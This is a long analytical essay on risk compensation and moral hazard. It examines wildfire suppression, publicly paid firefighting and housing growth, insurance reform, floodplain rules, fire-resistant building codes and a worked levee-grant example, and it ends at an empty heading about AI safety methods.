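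Trends in severe fire also differ between regions. *Are High-Severity Fires Burning at Much Higher Rates Recently than Historically*, from 2015, cites research that found clear increases in the southern Rockies and in parts of Arizona and New Mexico, but not in the northern Rockies or the Pacific Northwest. Results for California's Sierra Nevada were mixed, and one study with more complete data found no trend. These data stop before the very large fires of the past decade, so the lack of a trend in some regions is weak evidence about today.

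The clearest dispute concerns chaparral, the dense shrubland of southern California. In *Fire mosaics in southern California and northern Baja California* (1983), the geographer Richard Minnich used satellite images from 1972 to 1980 to compare the two sides of the Mexican border. Firefighters had put out fires for decades on the American side but much less on the Mexican side. Minnich found that suppression had reduced the number of fires but not the area burned, because the remaining fires were larger. In his view, many small fires in Mexico had left patches of young shrubs that stopped later fires, while California's unbroken stretches of old shrubs fed huge ones.

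The ecologist Jon Keeley and two colleagues challenged Minnich's argument in *Reexamining fire suppression impacts on brushland fire regimes* (1999), using California fire records going back to 1910. If Minnich were right, fires should have become larger and less frequent as suppression continued, but they hadn't. Large fires also didn't depend on old shrubs. More fires occurred where more people lived, which suggests that firefighters were mostly offsetting the extra fires that people started.

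Keeley's case seems stronger for southern California. His records cover most of a century, while Minnich compared two places over nine years, and those places differ in more than their firefighting. The Santa Ana winds, which blow hot, dry air from the desert towards the coast, are stronger north of the border and can drive a fire through young shrubs as well as old ones. Fires that come too often can also kill chaparral and let in grass, which catches fire more easily.

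Letting more fires burn would probably not have prevented the Los Angeles fires of 2025, which spread from chaparral into neighbourhoods in very strong winds. Those fires are therefore weak evidence against letting mild fires burn in a remote pine forest.

### How much is climate, and how much is fuel?

Fires in the American West have grown over the same decades that the climate has warmed and fuel has built up. Wion and colleagues think that denser forests and more fuel are main causes of the severe fires in the Jemez Mountains, amid a long drought. To separate the effects of warming and fuel, we have to find places or outcomes where only one applies.

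Firefighting has changed the fuel in high, cold forests relatively little. In *Rocky Mountain subalpine forests now burning more than any time in recent millennia*, Higuera and colleagues (2021) found that fire had increased there too, which points to climate as a cause. In *Impact of anthropogenic climate change on wildfire across western US forests*, Abatzoglou and Williams (2016) estimated that nearly twice as much forest burned between 1984 and 2015 as would have burned without human-caused warming.

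Fuel seems to matter more for how severely a forest burns once a fire arrives. Kreider and colleagues cite studies that found fires were less severe and more varied in their effects in protected areas, where firefighters tend to put out fewer fires. That fits both the suppression paradox and the suppression bias, but protected areas also tend to be more remote, less heavily logged and at higher elevations, so firefighting may not explain the whole difference.

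Climate and fuel multiply each other's effects, so there is no single correct way to divide the blame between them. If a drier climate alone would double the severely burned area and extra fuel alone would raise it by half, the two together would triple it, an increase of 200%. Climate alone accounts for 100 percentage points of that increase and fuel alone for 50. The other 50 appear only when both are present.

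Wet weather also helped the 10 a.m. policy look successful in its early decades. KPBS notes that the middle of the twentieth century was relatively moist and that the West began to dry out towards the century's end. When dry years returned, forests had decades of extra fuel, and we would expect large fires to increase then even if suppression had only postponed them.

### Does total harm rise?

Area burned is a poor measure of harm to people. The Spokane fires covered about 40 square kilometres, roughly 0.1% of the area that burned in the United States in 2026. They destroyed 833 homes and caused more than $1 billion of losses, according to KJZZ. The Coleman Creek Fire in Oregon covered more than 1,200 square kilometres, mostly ranching country. A policy that let more remote land burn but stopped more fires near towns could increase the area burned and still reduce harm.

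A fair account of suppression has to include the homes, lives and timber it saved, which are hard to count because nobody sees the fires that would have happened. It also has to include the cost of firefighting. Federal spending on suppression passed $2 billion in 2017, six times as much as in the 1990s.

Utah Public Radio's *This year's deadly fire season has slowed down* (2026) reports that Vicki Christiansen, a former Forest Service chief, told a panel that aggressive suppression may have contributed to firefighter deaths in 2026. Eighteen people had died fighting fires by mid-October, compared with a ten-year average of 15.5. That difference could easily be due to chance, and five of the deaths were in helicopter crashes. The Forest Service replies that early attack keeps firefighters safer by stopping fires from growing into long, complex operations. Both could be right, since attacking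 a fire early endangers the crew sent to it but may reduce the number of crews needed later.

The effect of suppression on smoke is harder to assess. Putting out a fire prevents its smoke, or only delays it if the same fuel burns later. KJZZ describes 2026 as one of the worst smoke years in decades. Kreider and colleagues think milder fires could reduce the harm to health from the smoke of large fires, though the milder fires would produce smaller amounts of smoke more often. People near a forest might well prefer a hazy week every few years to a month of dense smoke once in a generation, but nobody has shown that the total harm would be lower everywhere.

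The answer also depends on the period considered. Suppose fires in a forest would do $10 million of damage a year without suppression. Suppression cuts this to $2 million for sixty years, until the build-up of fuel raises it to $20 million. By then suppression has saved $480 million, and the extra $10 million a year in damage would take another 48 years to cancel that out. A study would therefore make the policy look excellent if it covered only the first sixty years, and terrible if it covered only the years just after. The later losses also fall on different people from those who benefited.

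In dry forests that once burned often, suppression has probably increased severe burning over the past century, though grazing, logging and climate have also contributed. It is much less clear whether suppression has increased total harm to people across the United States. In chaparral and high-elevation forests, there is only a weak case that it has made fires worse by letting fuel build up. Near towns, stopping a fire early is usually worth the extra fuel left behind, especially if foresters then thin the trees or burn the undergrowth deliberately.

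Abandoning suppression would not restore the forests that existed before the 10 a.m. policy. A fire in a thicket on a hot, windy day will kill most of the trees, regardless of how a fire there would have burned in 1850. The important decision now is which fires to put out. A mild fire in a remote forest removes fuel and does little damage, so there is little to gain from stopping it. Kreider's progressive rule is based on this idea, though Kreider and colleagues admit that it may not always be practical or safe, and that a drier climate and more houses near wildland leave fewer chances to use it.

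Managers also have strong reasons to put out mild fires. Bobbie Scopa, a veteran firefighter, told KPBS that anyone who lets a fire burn "owns" everything bad that follows. A manager whose fire escapes will face an inquiry, but nobody will blame a manager for a severe fire forty years after a crew put out a mild one. Suppression may also increase public demand for more suppression, because most people see only disasters when firefighters stop nearly every mild fire.

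## Does publicly paid firefighting encourage building in fire-prone places?

Crews who stop a wildfire before it reaches a town make it safer to live beside a forest. Because taxpayers pay those crews, living there is also cheaper. Either effect could lead people to build more houses within reach of fires.

Suppose a house at the forest's edge costs $300,000 to build, and taxpayers will spend another $60,000 over the years protecting it from fire. A buyer who thinks the house is worth $320,000 will build it, even though it costs $360,000 in all. This is moral hazard, and it doesn't matter whether she knows how large the taxpayers' bill is, because she doesn't pay it. Where land is scarce, landowners can capture some of the saving by charging more for a plot, but where land is plentiful, the main result is more houses.

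Local officials, who decide where people may build, have a similar incentive. The federal government pays to fight fires that start on its own land, and refunds 75% of what states and cities spend on some large fires elsewhere. State taxpayers cover much of the rest. Fighting fires in four northwestern states cost $620 million in 2024, according to *How the Northwest’s Wildfire Crisis is a Sprawl Crisis* (2026), a blog post by California YIMBY, a group that campaigns for denser housing.

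A buyer might also build beside a forest because crews are likely to save her house, even if she had to pay them herself. That would be risk compensation. The best research on firefighting and housing measures only the effect of not charging homeowners for protection.

### What taxpayers spend to protect a house

For *Moral Hazard, Wildfires, and the Economic Incidence of Natural Disasters* (2019), Baylis and Boomhower collected firefighting records from six federal and state agencies, partly through freedom-of-information requests. They linked 4,581 fires, each larger than 1.2 square kilometres, to 9.1 million homes near wild vegetation in 11 western states. The agencies had spent $10.5 billion fighting those fires.

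To estimate how much firefighting spending is due to houses, Baylis and Boomhower compared fires in the same national forest that happened to start at different distances from the nearest home, accounting for season, year, weather, slope and vegetation. Costs fell steeply with distance from homes. They estimate that a fire starting within 5 km of a house would have cost about 70% less if there had been no homes within 25 km, and 90% less if there had been none within 40 km.

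The pattern was at least as strong for fires started by lightning, which matters because people start many of the fires near houses, and those fires might be harder to put out for other reasons. Forest Service managers had also told government auditors that 50% to 95% of their firefighting costs went to protecting private structures, and using the middle of that range gave similar results. The data still have a weakness, because they cover only large fires. Crews attack fires near houses quickly, so the ones that still grow large may be unusually difficult. Allowing for wind and dryness should remove some of this bias, but perhaps not all.

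The number of houses mattered much less than whether there were any. Here is what the estimates imply for a fire that would cost $1 million to fight with no homes within 30 km:

| Homes within 30 km | Cost of fighting the fire | Extra cost per home |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 million | – |
| 30 | almost $2 million | about $30,000 |
| 300 | $5 million | about $13,300 |
| 10,000 | $6.5 million | $550 |

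Crews need about the same bulldozers and aircraft to stop a fire in front of a village as in front of a town. Beyond about one home per 2.5 hectares, extra homes add very little to the cost of firefighting. Free protection is therefore worth most to people who build a few scattered houses in fire-prone places.

Baylis and Boomhower divided each fire's extra cost among the homes within 40 km, giving nearer homes a larger share. They averaged the costs over groups of homes with similar fire hazard, density and region, as an insurer might, and added up the expected future costs for each home. In the published version of the study, *The Economic Incidence of Wildfire Suppression in the United States* (2023), they conclude that this subsidy can exceed 20% of a home's value. Headwaters Economics, a research group that mapped the published results, reports expected costs of $2,300 or less for half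 of the homes, nearly $12,000 or more for 5%, and over $38,000 for 1%.

### How many extra houses?

In their 2019 draft, Baylis and Boomhower roughly estimate how many homes exist only because their owners don't pay for this protection. They assume that builders can supply as many houses as people want without prices rising, and that a 1% rise in the cost of living in a place would reduce the number of homes there by 1%. In the most dangerous and most thinly settled places, the subsidy is worth 36% of a home's value. Charging for protection would raise the cost of a $300,000 house there to $408,000, so free protection cuts the price by just over a quarter. They estimate that it increased the number of homes in the most heavily subsidised places by up to 27%.

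Only 11,000 homeowners live in the places with the 36% subsidy. Across all the areas above the lowest class of fire hazard, the estimated increase in the number of homes is 2.3%, or about 84,000. In the lowest class, the subsidy averages 0.8% of a home's value and adds another 37,000 homes.

These numbers could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Baylis and Boomhower cite studies in which people respond to housing costs anywhere from about a quarter as strongly to twice as strongly as their own estimate assumes, which would put the 2.3% anywhere between 0.6% and 4.6%. The published costs per home are also about 50% higher than the draft's, so the draft probably understates the extra building. More importantly, nobody observed the extra houses. Researchers can compare land with and without levees, but Baylis and Boomhower know of no part of the United States where firefighters don't try to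 save homes, which a similar comparison would require.

Even the higher figures imply a small offset. By the break-even condition, 2.3% more houses would cancel firefighting's benefit to houses only if crews prevented less than about 2.2% of the losses. In the places with 27% more homes, crews would need to prevent about 21% to break even. *Priorities and Effectiveness in Wildfire Management* (2022), which compared the edges of more than 1,400 past fires with the location of nearby property, found that fires are more likely to stop as they approach homes, especially expensive ones. The paper doesn't report what share of losses this prevents, but a share as low as 2% seems implausible.

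The true offset is probably larger than calculated here. Free protection may also lead owners to clear less brush or choose cheaper roofs, effects that Baylis and Boomhower could not measure. Their estimate leaves out anyone who moves to the forest's edge because firefighters make it safer.

New houses can also bring new fires, since people start many wildfires. Baylis and Boomhower found weak evidence that an extra 1,000 homes in a thinly settled area means about 4% more large fires each year. Kestelman found that the first homes on undeveloped land make a wildfire more likely, while homes beyond the first 300 make it less likely. Kestelman's two methods give very different estimates of the effect's size, so its direction is more believable than its size.

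The clearest harm from the subsidy may be its cost. Between 1985 and 2017, wildfires did $51 billion of property damage in the United States, and federal agencies alone spent $43 billion fighting them. If defending scattered homes costs more than their residents gain by living there, the country is worse off even if none of the homes burn.

### Why houses spread into fire country

The wildland-urban interface is the zone where houses meet or mix with wild vegetation. *Rising wildfire risk to houses in the United States* (Radeloff, Mockrin and colleagues, 2023) found that the number of houses there grew from 30 million in 1990 to 44 million in 2020. Wildfires burned across land that held 64,000 houses in the 1990s and 148,000 in the 2010s. Most houses inside a fire's perimeter survive, but more than 55,000 burned between 2010 and 2022.

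Radeloff and colleagues attribute 47% of the increase in houses reached by fire to new housing and 53% to the larger area burned. New building is therefore a big part of the problem, but firefighting subsidies explain little of the building. The 121,000 extra homes that Baylis and Boomhower attribute to the subsidy are about 1.4% of the western homes they studied. Even if all of them were built after 1990, the subsidy would account for less than 5% of the growth in housing there, assuming that part of the West grew as fast as the national zone.

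The housing market seems to matter far more than publicly paid firefighting. Builders and owners added 5.7 million houses to the zone in each of the two decades before 2010, but only 2.6 million in the decade after the 2008 crash, although taxpayers kept paying for firefighting. Radeloff and colleagues also note that American housing has grown much faster than the population over the past fifty years, because households have become smaller and more people own second homes.

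Many people who buy homes in fire-prone places are paying for the scenery. 1000 Friends of Oregon, a group that campaigns against sprawl, says in *Reducing wildfire risk is an economic development strategy* that over 80% of the vacation homes built in the state in recent years are in or near the zone. In a press release carried by YubaNet, the research institute Resources for the Future reports that the most valuable tenth of western homes are 70% more likely to be in high-hazard areas than homes of median value, measured by county.

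Other buyers want somewhere cheap. Baylis and Boomhower found that lower-value homes receive larger subsidies on average, because protection costs most in rural areas with low land values. They add that zoning limits in cities and tax breaks on mortgage interest push building outwards. The subsidy is a minor cause, but we can't rank the major ones because neither they nor Radeloff and colleagues estimate how much each contributes.

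Fires don't seem to deter builders. By 2020, the land that burned in the 1990s held 142,000 houses, an increase of 120% since 1990, compared with 37% for the country as a whole. Some of this gap is to be expected, because the number of houses on the edge of a growing suburb can easily double when there are few to begin with.

Buildings that fires reach have also become more likely to be destroyed. *Rising rates of wildfire building destruction in the conterminous United States* (Carlson, 2025) found that fires destroyed 10% of the buildings they reached between 2002 and 2012 and 32% between 2013 and 2022. More buildings being exposed to fire can't alone explain that rise, which may partly reflect more extreme fires.

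### Why fire managers keep putting fires out

More houses near a forest give managers a stronger reason to put out every fire, which leaves more fuel for later ones. Calkin, Thompson and Finney (2015), in *Negative consequences of positive feedbacks in US wildfire management*, describe a loop in which this fuel makes the fires that escape control worse, and the damage leads politicians to ask for still more firefighting.

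Managers have little reason to let fires burn, since people blame them for a fire they let burn but not for the fuel left by one they put out. They also face little pressure to limit spending, because the budget process gives them only weak feedback about costs. In a survey that Calkin and colleagues cite, federal managers tended to choose the more expensive strategy even when the risk to homes, nature and firefighters was the same. Another study found that agencies spent more per hectare on fires that got more media coverage, and on fires in the districts of senior members of Congress.

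Colorado is an example of how the public assigns blame for fires. In 2012, a fire that the state's forest service had lit to reduce fuel escaped, killed three people and burned 23 homes. The state stripped the service of responsibility for wildfires and restricted deliberate burning. Three other fires around the same time also killed three people and burned 1,091 homes, and the state responded by paying for firefighting aircraft. The state aimed to keep 98% of fires near homes smaller than 4 hectares, but Calkin and colleagues note that the disasters come from the other 2%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because an agency deserves more blame for starting a fire than for failing to stop one. Still, any manager could conclude that burning off fuel puts their career at risk.

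Firefighting and related costs rose from 17% of the Forest Service's budget in 1995 to 51% in 2014, while funding for managing vegetation and watersheds fell by 22%. Some of the work lost to those cuts would have made later fires milder.

### Insurance since the Los Angeles fires

Insurance premiums could still deter people from building on dangerous land, even though they cover only expected damage and not the cost of firefighting. In California, insurers began withdrawing from such land before the fires of January 2025. The Los Angeles Times' *From Watts to L.A. wildfires* (2026) describes how State Farm, Allstate, Farmers and others began dropping thousands of policies in early 2022. Many owners who lost coverage turned to the FAIR Plan, an insurer of last resort that the state created in 1968 and that private insurers run and fund. It covers fire but not theft, liability or water damage.

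California's FAIR Plan had about 140,000 policies in 2016 and nearly 700,000 by June 2026, according to CBS News' *California FAIR Plan rates jump nearly 30%*. If every property it insured were destroyed, the losses would come to $788 billion. Its rates rose by an average of 29.1% in October 2026, which means many owners in dangerous places now pay more for less cover.

Homeowners insured by California's FAIR Plan still don't bear the whole risk. If the plan can't pay its claims, its member insurers must make up the shortfall. After the Los Angeles fires, they passed some of that cost on to policyholders across the state through surcharges, which a judge refused to block. Infobae's *El seguro estatal contra incendios de California ya cubre 696.000 propiedades* (2026) reports that policyholders must bear the costs above $500 million. Cedric Snow, a former member of the plan's executive committee,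 thinks the yearly chance of a $4 to $5 billion shortfall has risen from at most 1 in 500 to between 1 in 100 and 1 in 75.

The Los Angeles Times also cites research showing that capped rates make low-risk towns such as Coalinga subsidise expensive, fire-prone areas such as Pacific Palisades. People in low-risk areas therefore help pay for houses in fire-prone ones through their insurance premiums as well as their taxes. The state increased this subsidy when it required the plan to insure homes for up to $3 million.

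When insurers charge for risk, owners have a reason to reduce it. Phil Burton, a homeowner in Napa County, told CBS News that his premium approached $10,000 a year after his insurer dropped him and he joined the FAIR Plan. He made his property more fire-resistant, sent insurers the evidence and found private cover for less than half the price. But he had started clearing brush after a fire came close in 2020, so the premium wasn't his only motive. LAist's *Insurers say they’re starting to write new California homeowner policies* (2026) suggests that more owners may soon be able to leave the plan, though how many is unclear.

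In January 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom suspended environmental and coastal permit reviews by executive order for people replacing homes lost in the Los Angeles fires. Faster permits help families return, but they also let people rebuild in fire-prone places before anyone has considered whether all of the homes should be there.

Past fires suggest that many families won't return. Baylis, Boomhower and colleagues (2026), in *The Distribution and Consequences of Natural Disasters*, linked damage records from more than 100 American wildfires to tax and census data. Four years after a fire, half of the destroyed addresses were still empty, and the people living at the others had substantially higher incomes than the previous residents. Within the burned areas, poorer households had been more likely to lose their homes. Burned land can still see the rapid building that Radeloff and colleagues found,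 because fires destroy only a minority of the houses they reach and builders can add new ones on other plots.

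## Which measures keep added exposure from cancelling protection?

When taxpayers pay for a levee or a fire crew, a dangerous place becomes safer and cheaper to live in, and more people move there. Governments have tried to keep this added exposure from cancelling the protection by restricting building, charging people for the risk, requiring stronger houses, and allowing small floods and fires.

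### Building rules on floodplains

Towns in the US federal flood insurance programme must require builders to raise new houses on the 100-year floodplain above the flood level. Ostriker and Russo (2022), in *The Effects of Floodplain Regulation on Housing Markets*, measured what these rules did in Florida over about 40 years. They compared land just inside the floodplain boundary with land just outside it, using the earliest flood maps, mostly from around 1980. Owners have since had decades to get their land removed from the maps, so the current ones partly reflect where people have built.

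Development is now 9% lower just inside the floodplain boundary. The rules also raised the share of houses built above flood level by 27 percentage points. Using a model of the housing market, Ostriker and Russo estimate that the rules cut expected flood damage by 60%, a quarter of it because people built elsewhere and three quarters because the remaining houses were built higher. In a later LSE blog summary, they say the rules reduced new floodplain development by almost a fifth.

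Property on the floodplain would have to grow 2.5-fold to cancel a 60% reduction in damage, but rules that require raised houses discourage building there. Raising a house adds about 25% to its construction cost, and buyers don't pay more for the added safety. A taxpayer-funded levee encourages building because it makes the same land cheaper to use. Whether a protection attracts more people seems to depend partly on who pays for it.

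Because the rules treat all the land inside the line alike, raising a house on fairly safe land can cost more than the damage it prevents, while too many houses still go up in the most dangerous places. Ostriker and Russo estimate that the rules achieve at best a tenth of the possible gain in welfare. A tax equal to each house's expected flood damage would do much better, raising welfare by more than $2,700 per new house.

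Towns can also keep people off floodplains without a tax. Agopian, Hino and colleagues, in *A Nationwide Analysis of Community-Level Floodplain Development Outcomes and Key Influences*, compared the share of each community's new development that went onto its floodplain with the floodplain's share of the community's buildable land. A town with 20% of its buildable land on the floodplain but 10% of its new development there scores 0.5. Only 26% of the 18,548 communities scored above 1 between 2001 and 2019, although builders put 844,000 homes on floodplains in those years.

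A score below 1 doesn't prove that a town's rules work, because some floodplains are too wet to attract builders. Better evidence comes from New Jersey, where more than three quarters of towns reduced floodplain development after 2000 and about a quarter ended it. Grist's *The US is finally curbing floodplain development, new research shows* (2024) reports that they used ordinary zoning changes and refused permits. But New Jersey had already built on most of its coast, so some towns may have had little land left to develop. The rules apply only where the official maps show a flood zone, and three quarters of the homes that Hurricane Harvey damaged in the Houston area in 2017 were outside those zones.

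Political pressure can weaken flood-zone rules through exemptions for individual plots. These exemptions leave gaps and indentations in a zone, so Ostriker and Russo (2025), in *The Shape of Regulation*, measured how irregular Florida's flood zones had become. The zones grew more irregular between about 1980 and 2017, especially where more people had built. The change was unrelated to flood risk, and in Miami-Dade County there was no sign that owners had raised their land to earn the exemptions. Some of the changes may have corrected real errors, and the effect has been limited so far, as 80% of the land kept the same status throughout.

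### Withdrawing subsidies

In the 1980s Congress withdrew federal flood insurance, infrastructure money and disaster aid from designated stretches of coast. People could still build there. RFF's *Fewer Federal Incentives May Help At-Risk Communities Adapt to Climate Change* (2024) reports that 40 years later these areas had 83% fewer buildings per acre than similar areas that had kept their subsidies.

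This effect is far larger than the few per cent of extra homes that Baylis and Boomhower attributed to free firefighting. But hardly anyone could live on a barrier island without the roads and water pipes that federal money can pay for, whereas a house at the edge of a forest may need only a driveway. The coastal result also doesn't show which of the three subsidies mattered most.

Some building moved to neighbouring land, where density increased. That could have cancelled the gain, but flood damage fell there too, apparently because the undeveloped coast absorbed some of the water. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Studies Examine the Effectiveness of the Coastal Barrier Resources Act* cites an estimate that the policy saves $930 million a year in flood insurance claims.

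The policy also made these places more exclusive. Household incomes in the designated areas were 19% higher than in the comparison areas, and rents took up a larger share of income. Development increased in some states, where the researchers suspect that state and local governments had replaced the federal subsidies with their own.

### Buying people out

Once people live on a floodplain, a government can offer to buy their homes. In a typical American buyout, the local government pays what the house was worth before the flood, demolishes it and keeps the land open. This removes the exposure permanently, but it is expensive. In April 2026 FEMA granted more than $26 million, or about $350,000 per home, to cover 75% of the cost of buying out 75 North Carolina homes damaged by Hurricane Helene.

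Buyouts are also slow. NRDC's *Going Under* reviewed nearly 30 years of records and found a median of more than five years between a flood and the completion of a buyout project. Meanwhile, owners may have to keep paying the mortgage on a house they can't live in. According to the Environmental Defense Fund's *New Report Shows How States Can Fund Home Buyouts*, many drop out or sell to an unsuspecting buyer. A sale leaves the flood risk unchanged and passes the loss to someone who knows less about it.

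The buyouts are few compared with new building. WHQR's *FEMA approves ‘severely stalled’ home buyouts for Helene survivors, despite funding freeze* (2026) reports that 683 people had applied in North Carolina. At the average pace Agopian and colleagues found, American builders put that many homes on floodplains in about five days. Buying the land before anyone builds there is cheaper. Research summarised by PreventionWeb found that the flood damage this avoids outweighs the cost overall, most clearly where the yearly chance of a flood is at least 5%.

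### Flood insurance that charges for the risk

Federal flood insurance used to charge many owners too little. FEMA (2025) reports that over 50 years the programme collected $60 billion in premiums and paid out $96 billion in claims, expenses and interest. Owners in flood-prone places therefore had less reason to move or to raise their houses.

In October 2021 FEMA began a reform called Risk Rating 2.0, which sets a premium for each building from its expected flood losses and the cost of rebuilding it. Buyers of new policies pay the full price immediately. The law limits most increases on existing policies to 18% a year, so doubling a premium takes a little over four years.

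Gourevitch, Snyder and Kousky (2025), in *Effects of Risk-based Pricing Reform on Flood Insurance Uptake*, found that the full price is 63% higher than the old one, or $433 a year, in the median postal area. They compared places facing larger increases with places where premiums will rise by at most 8%. Here is how many fewer policies there were by October 2024:

| Eventual rise in the median premium | Change in new policies | Change in existing policies |
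|---|---|---|
| 8–34% | −11% | −5% |
| 34–94% | −24% | −9% |
| More than 94% | −39% | −13% |

More recent figures come from a private insurer that competes with the federal programme. Neptune Flood's *The $2.6+ Billion That Remains* puts the median cost of a new federal policy at $593 in 2021 and $1,134 in the first half of 2026. New contracts fell by 19% between 2021 and 2025.

The number of flood insurance policies can fall without fewer people living on floodplains. At 5% interest, an extra $433 a year is like adding about $8,700 to the price of a house, which might put off a few buyers. But anyone who goes without insurance avoids the charge, and only 48% of households in the official flood zones had cover even before the reform. In research on earlier price rises, about a third of the owners who gave up their policies did so in connection with selling the house, and the buyers were less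 likely to be insured. Gourevitch and colleagues, who cite this research, conclude that prices may change who has cover without changing how many people a flood can reach.

The reform has clearly raised prices and reduced cover, but nobody has yet shown that it reduces exposure. Private policies made up for only about a third of the federal policies lost by the end of 2023, and some of them may have gone to people who had no cover before. Where premiums will rise most, new policies fell by 60% in the poorest quarter of areas and by 32% in the richest. After a flood, uninsured families need more public aid, which brings back some of the moral hazard that the reform was meant to remove.

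The reform could work better if everyone on a floodplain had to pay the premium and the government gave poor households a fixed sum that didn't grow with their flood risk. Those households could then keep their cover and would still save money by moving somewhere safer. But Bankrate reports that in June 2025 a group of senators from nine states asked for a halt to the increases. It also notes that a seller can pass on a policy with its 18% cap, so buyers of older houses may not face the full price for years. New houses can't inherit an old policy, so the price signal is strongest for people deciding whether to build.

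### Fire-resistant houses

Stronger houses reduce vulnerability even if exposure keeps growing. Since 2008 California has required new houses in its most fire-prone areas to have fire-resistant roofs, walls, vents and decks. The rules built on codes adopted after a deadly fire in Oakland in 1991.

*Mandated versus Voluntary Adaptation to Natural Disasters* (Baylis and Boomhower, 2026) compares houses of different ages that wildfires have reached since 2000, in places with and without wildfire building codes. This helps to separate the effect of the codes from that of other improvements in newer houses. According to Wildfire Today, a house built in 2008 or later was 16 percentage points, or 40%, less likely to be destroyed than a 1990 house in the same fire.

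These figures imply that a fire destroys about 24% of the newer houses it reaches and 40% of the older ones. By the break-even condition, the number of houses would have to grow by 67% to cancel the benefit. The estimate already includes the effect of any carelessness, such as owners clearing less brush because their roof won't burn. It doesn't include extra building, but a code that makes houses more expensive is unlikely to cause much.

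The codes also protect the neighbours, because a burning house can set fire to the one next door. An owner who chooses a cheaper roof doesn't bear that cost, which is a good reason to make fire resistance compulsory. Baylis and Boomhower, quoted in The Lever's *Protecting Homes From the Next Climate Firestorm*, conclude that market failures, rather than poor value, explain why few people take these measures voluntarily.

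A code for new houses does nothing for old ones, so if a quarter of a town's houses meet it, the town's fire losses fall by only about 10%, plus any benefit to neighbouring houses. Governments can pay to strengthen the rest, but that is slow too. El Dorado County in California spent three years preparing a scheme for more than 500 homes, and NPR's *Communities are waiting on billions in disaster funding from the Trump administration* (2026) reported that the scheme was still waiting for FEMA's approval after more than a year. Headwaters Economics' *Tracking Western States Diverse Approaches to Wildfire Building Codes* lists Arizona, New Mexico, Idaho and Wyoming among the states that leave fire-resistant building requirements to local governments.

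### Making room for floods and fires

Starting in 2006, the Netherlands spent about €2.3 billion on a programme called Room for the River. At more than 30 places, engineers moved dikes back, lowered the land beside the river or dug extra channels so that the Rhine's branches could safely carry a flood of 16,000 cubic metres a second, up from 15,000. Raising the dikes could have achieved the same, but the water would have run higher between them and done more damage in a breach.

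Widening a river lowers the water for towns on both banks, whereas a levee can push water onto the neighbours. Widening also keeps builders off the land that the river now uses. UC Davis suggests similar measures for American rivers, including moving levees back, digging bypass channels and removing some levees. But a wider river takes up land, and some Dutch farmers and householders had to move. People behind the new dikes still don't experience small floods, so they may forget the danger as quickly as before.

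Foresters can let some wildfires burn in mild weather (managed wildfire) or light fires themselves (prescribed burning). The Northern Rockies Fire Science Network's *Fire suppression biases fires to be more extreme* (2026) argues that both can reverse the effects of putting out nearly every mild fire. Its evidence is the simulation by Kreider and colleagues, in which fires were less severe when crews tolerated mild ones. Field studies in western conifer forests have also found that wildfires generally burned much less severely, often less than half as severely, where crews had recently burned the undergrowth.

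A deliberate burn helps only if a wildfire arrives before the fuel grows back. If a plot has a 2% yearly chance of a wildfire and the effect lasts ten years, the burn has only an 18% chance of helping. Crews would have to burn five or six plots for each one where it helps, so it makes sense to start near towns and in forests that used to burn often. In chaparral, deliberate burning could make things worse.

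The US Forest Service has said that more than 99% of its prescribed fires go as planned, but it carries out thousands a year, so a few escape. In 2022, two of them in New Mexico grew into the largest wildfire in the state's recorded history, which burned about 1,400 square kilometres and several hundred homes. A fair comparison would weigh these losses against the damage that successful burns prevent, which is hard to measure. Managed wildfire carries a similar risk and has less political support now that the Forest Service fights every unplanned fire.

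### Protection that drivers can't trade for speed

Hedlund's conditions suggest two ways to keep drivers from offsetting a safety improvement with riskier driving. One is to choose protections they don't notice, such as a stronger car body that looks and handles like the old one. The other is to take away their freedom to respond, as an enforced speed limit does.

In the speed model used earlier to illustrate Peltzman's theory, the driver gave up more than half of a safety device's benefit by driving 26% faster. A speed limit that held her to her old speed would preserve all of the benefit. The limit matters even more to pedestrians, whom the device doesn't protect. If harm to them also grows with the square of speed, the faster driving raises it by 59%, and the limit prevents that increase.

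The driver would rather have the extra speed, so the case for the speed limit rests mainly on the people she endangers. The limit also controls only speed. She could still follow more closely, as the Oslo taxi drivers with anti-lock brakes did, or pay less attention. Hidden protections avoid this response only while drivers don't know about them, and carmakers like to advertise safety. Racing drivers seem to have responded to safer cars even though they couldn't feel the difference.

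### Checking a levee grant

A funder can estimate beforehand whether added exposure is likely to cancel a protection:

1. Estimate the direct benefit, assuming that nobody changes what they do.
2. Estimate how much exposure will grow because of the protection, and how soon.
3. Compare that growth with the break-even factor.
4. Find out who bears the remaining losses, including neighbours and taxpayers.
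5. If the margin is thin, make the grant conditional on a limit on exposure.

Suppose a town asks a foundation for $25 million to build a levee. The town's floodplain contains $240 million of property, and each year there is a 4% chance of a flood that would destroy a quarter of that property. The average loss is $2.4 million a year. Engineers estimate that the levee would reduce the yearly chance of a flood to 0.8%, including early failures, but they expect each flood to destroy half the property. The average loss would fall to $0.96 million a year, a direct benefit of $1.44 million a year.

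The break-even factor is 2.5 (2.4/0.96). If the levee protected only existing streets, it would be very unlikely to make the town grow that much. But the plan also encloses a large empty field, where developers intend to build $300 million of houses over twenty years that they wouldn't build without the levee. Property behind the levee would then be worth 2.25 times what it would have been otherwise, which is only slightly below the break-even factor.

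The levee would also raise the yearly chance of a flood from 4% to 5% in a village on the opposite bank. The village has $80 million of property and also loses a quarter of it in each flood, so its average loss rises by $0.2 million a year. Here are the average yearly losses once the field has filled, in millions of dollars:

| | Town | Village | Saving from the levee |
|---|---|---|---|
| No levee | 2.40 | 0.80 | – |
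| Levee, field stays empty | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.24 |
| Levee, houses on the field | 2.16 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Levee, raised houses on the field that lose 20% in a flood | 1.44 | 1.00 | 0.76 |

If developers build on the field as planned, almost all of the levee's benefit disappears. The loss is slightly smaller because the levee saves more in the years before the houses go up. At 3% interest, fifty years of savings are worth about $10 million today if the field fills with houses and $32 million if it stays empty. The levee costs $25 million, so it is worth building only if construction on the field is limited.

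The foundation can't rely on the federal building rules, which stop applying behind an accredited levee. Making raised houses a condition of the grant would be a mistake here. If the houses cost $200 million to build, raising them would cost $50 million at the Florida estimate of 25%, far more than the flood damage it would prevent behind a good levee.

A better condition is for the town to buy the right to build on the field and give it up permanently. If that costs $3 million, the whole project costs $28 million and prevents losses worth $32 million. The price of the building rights roughly measures what people would gain by building there instead of somewhere else. If the owners wanted much more than $21 million, the present value of the extra flood losses that building would cause, it would be better to let people build and charge them for the risk, about $1,200 a year for a $300,000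 house.

The foundation should also insist that the town either protect the village or pay for its added losses. All of these conditions have to be in place before the foundation pays, because afterwards the town will have its levee, developers will be asking for permits, and the council will gain tax revenue from every house it allows.

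## In theory, could better AI safety methods make AI more dangerous?

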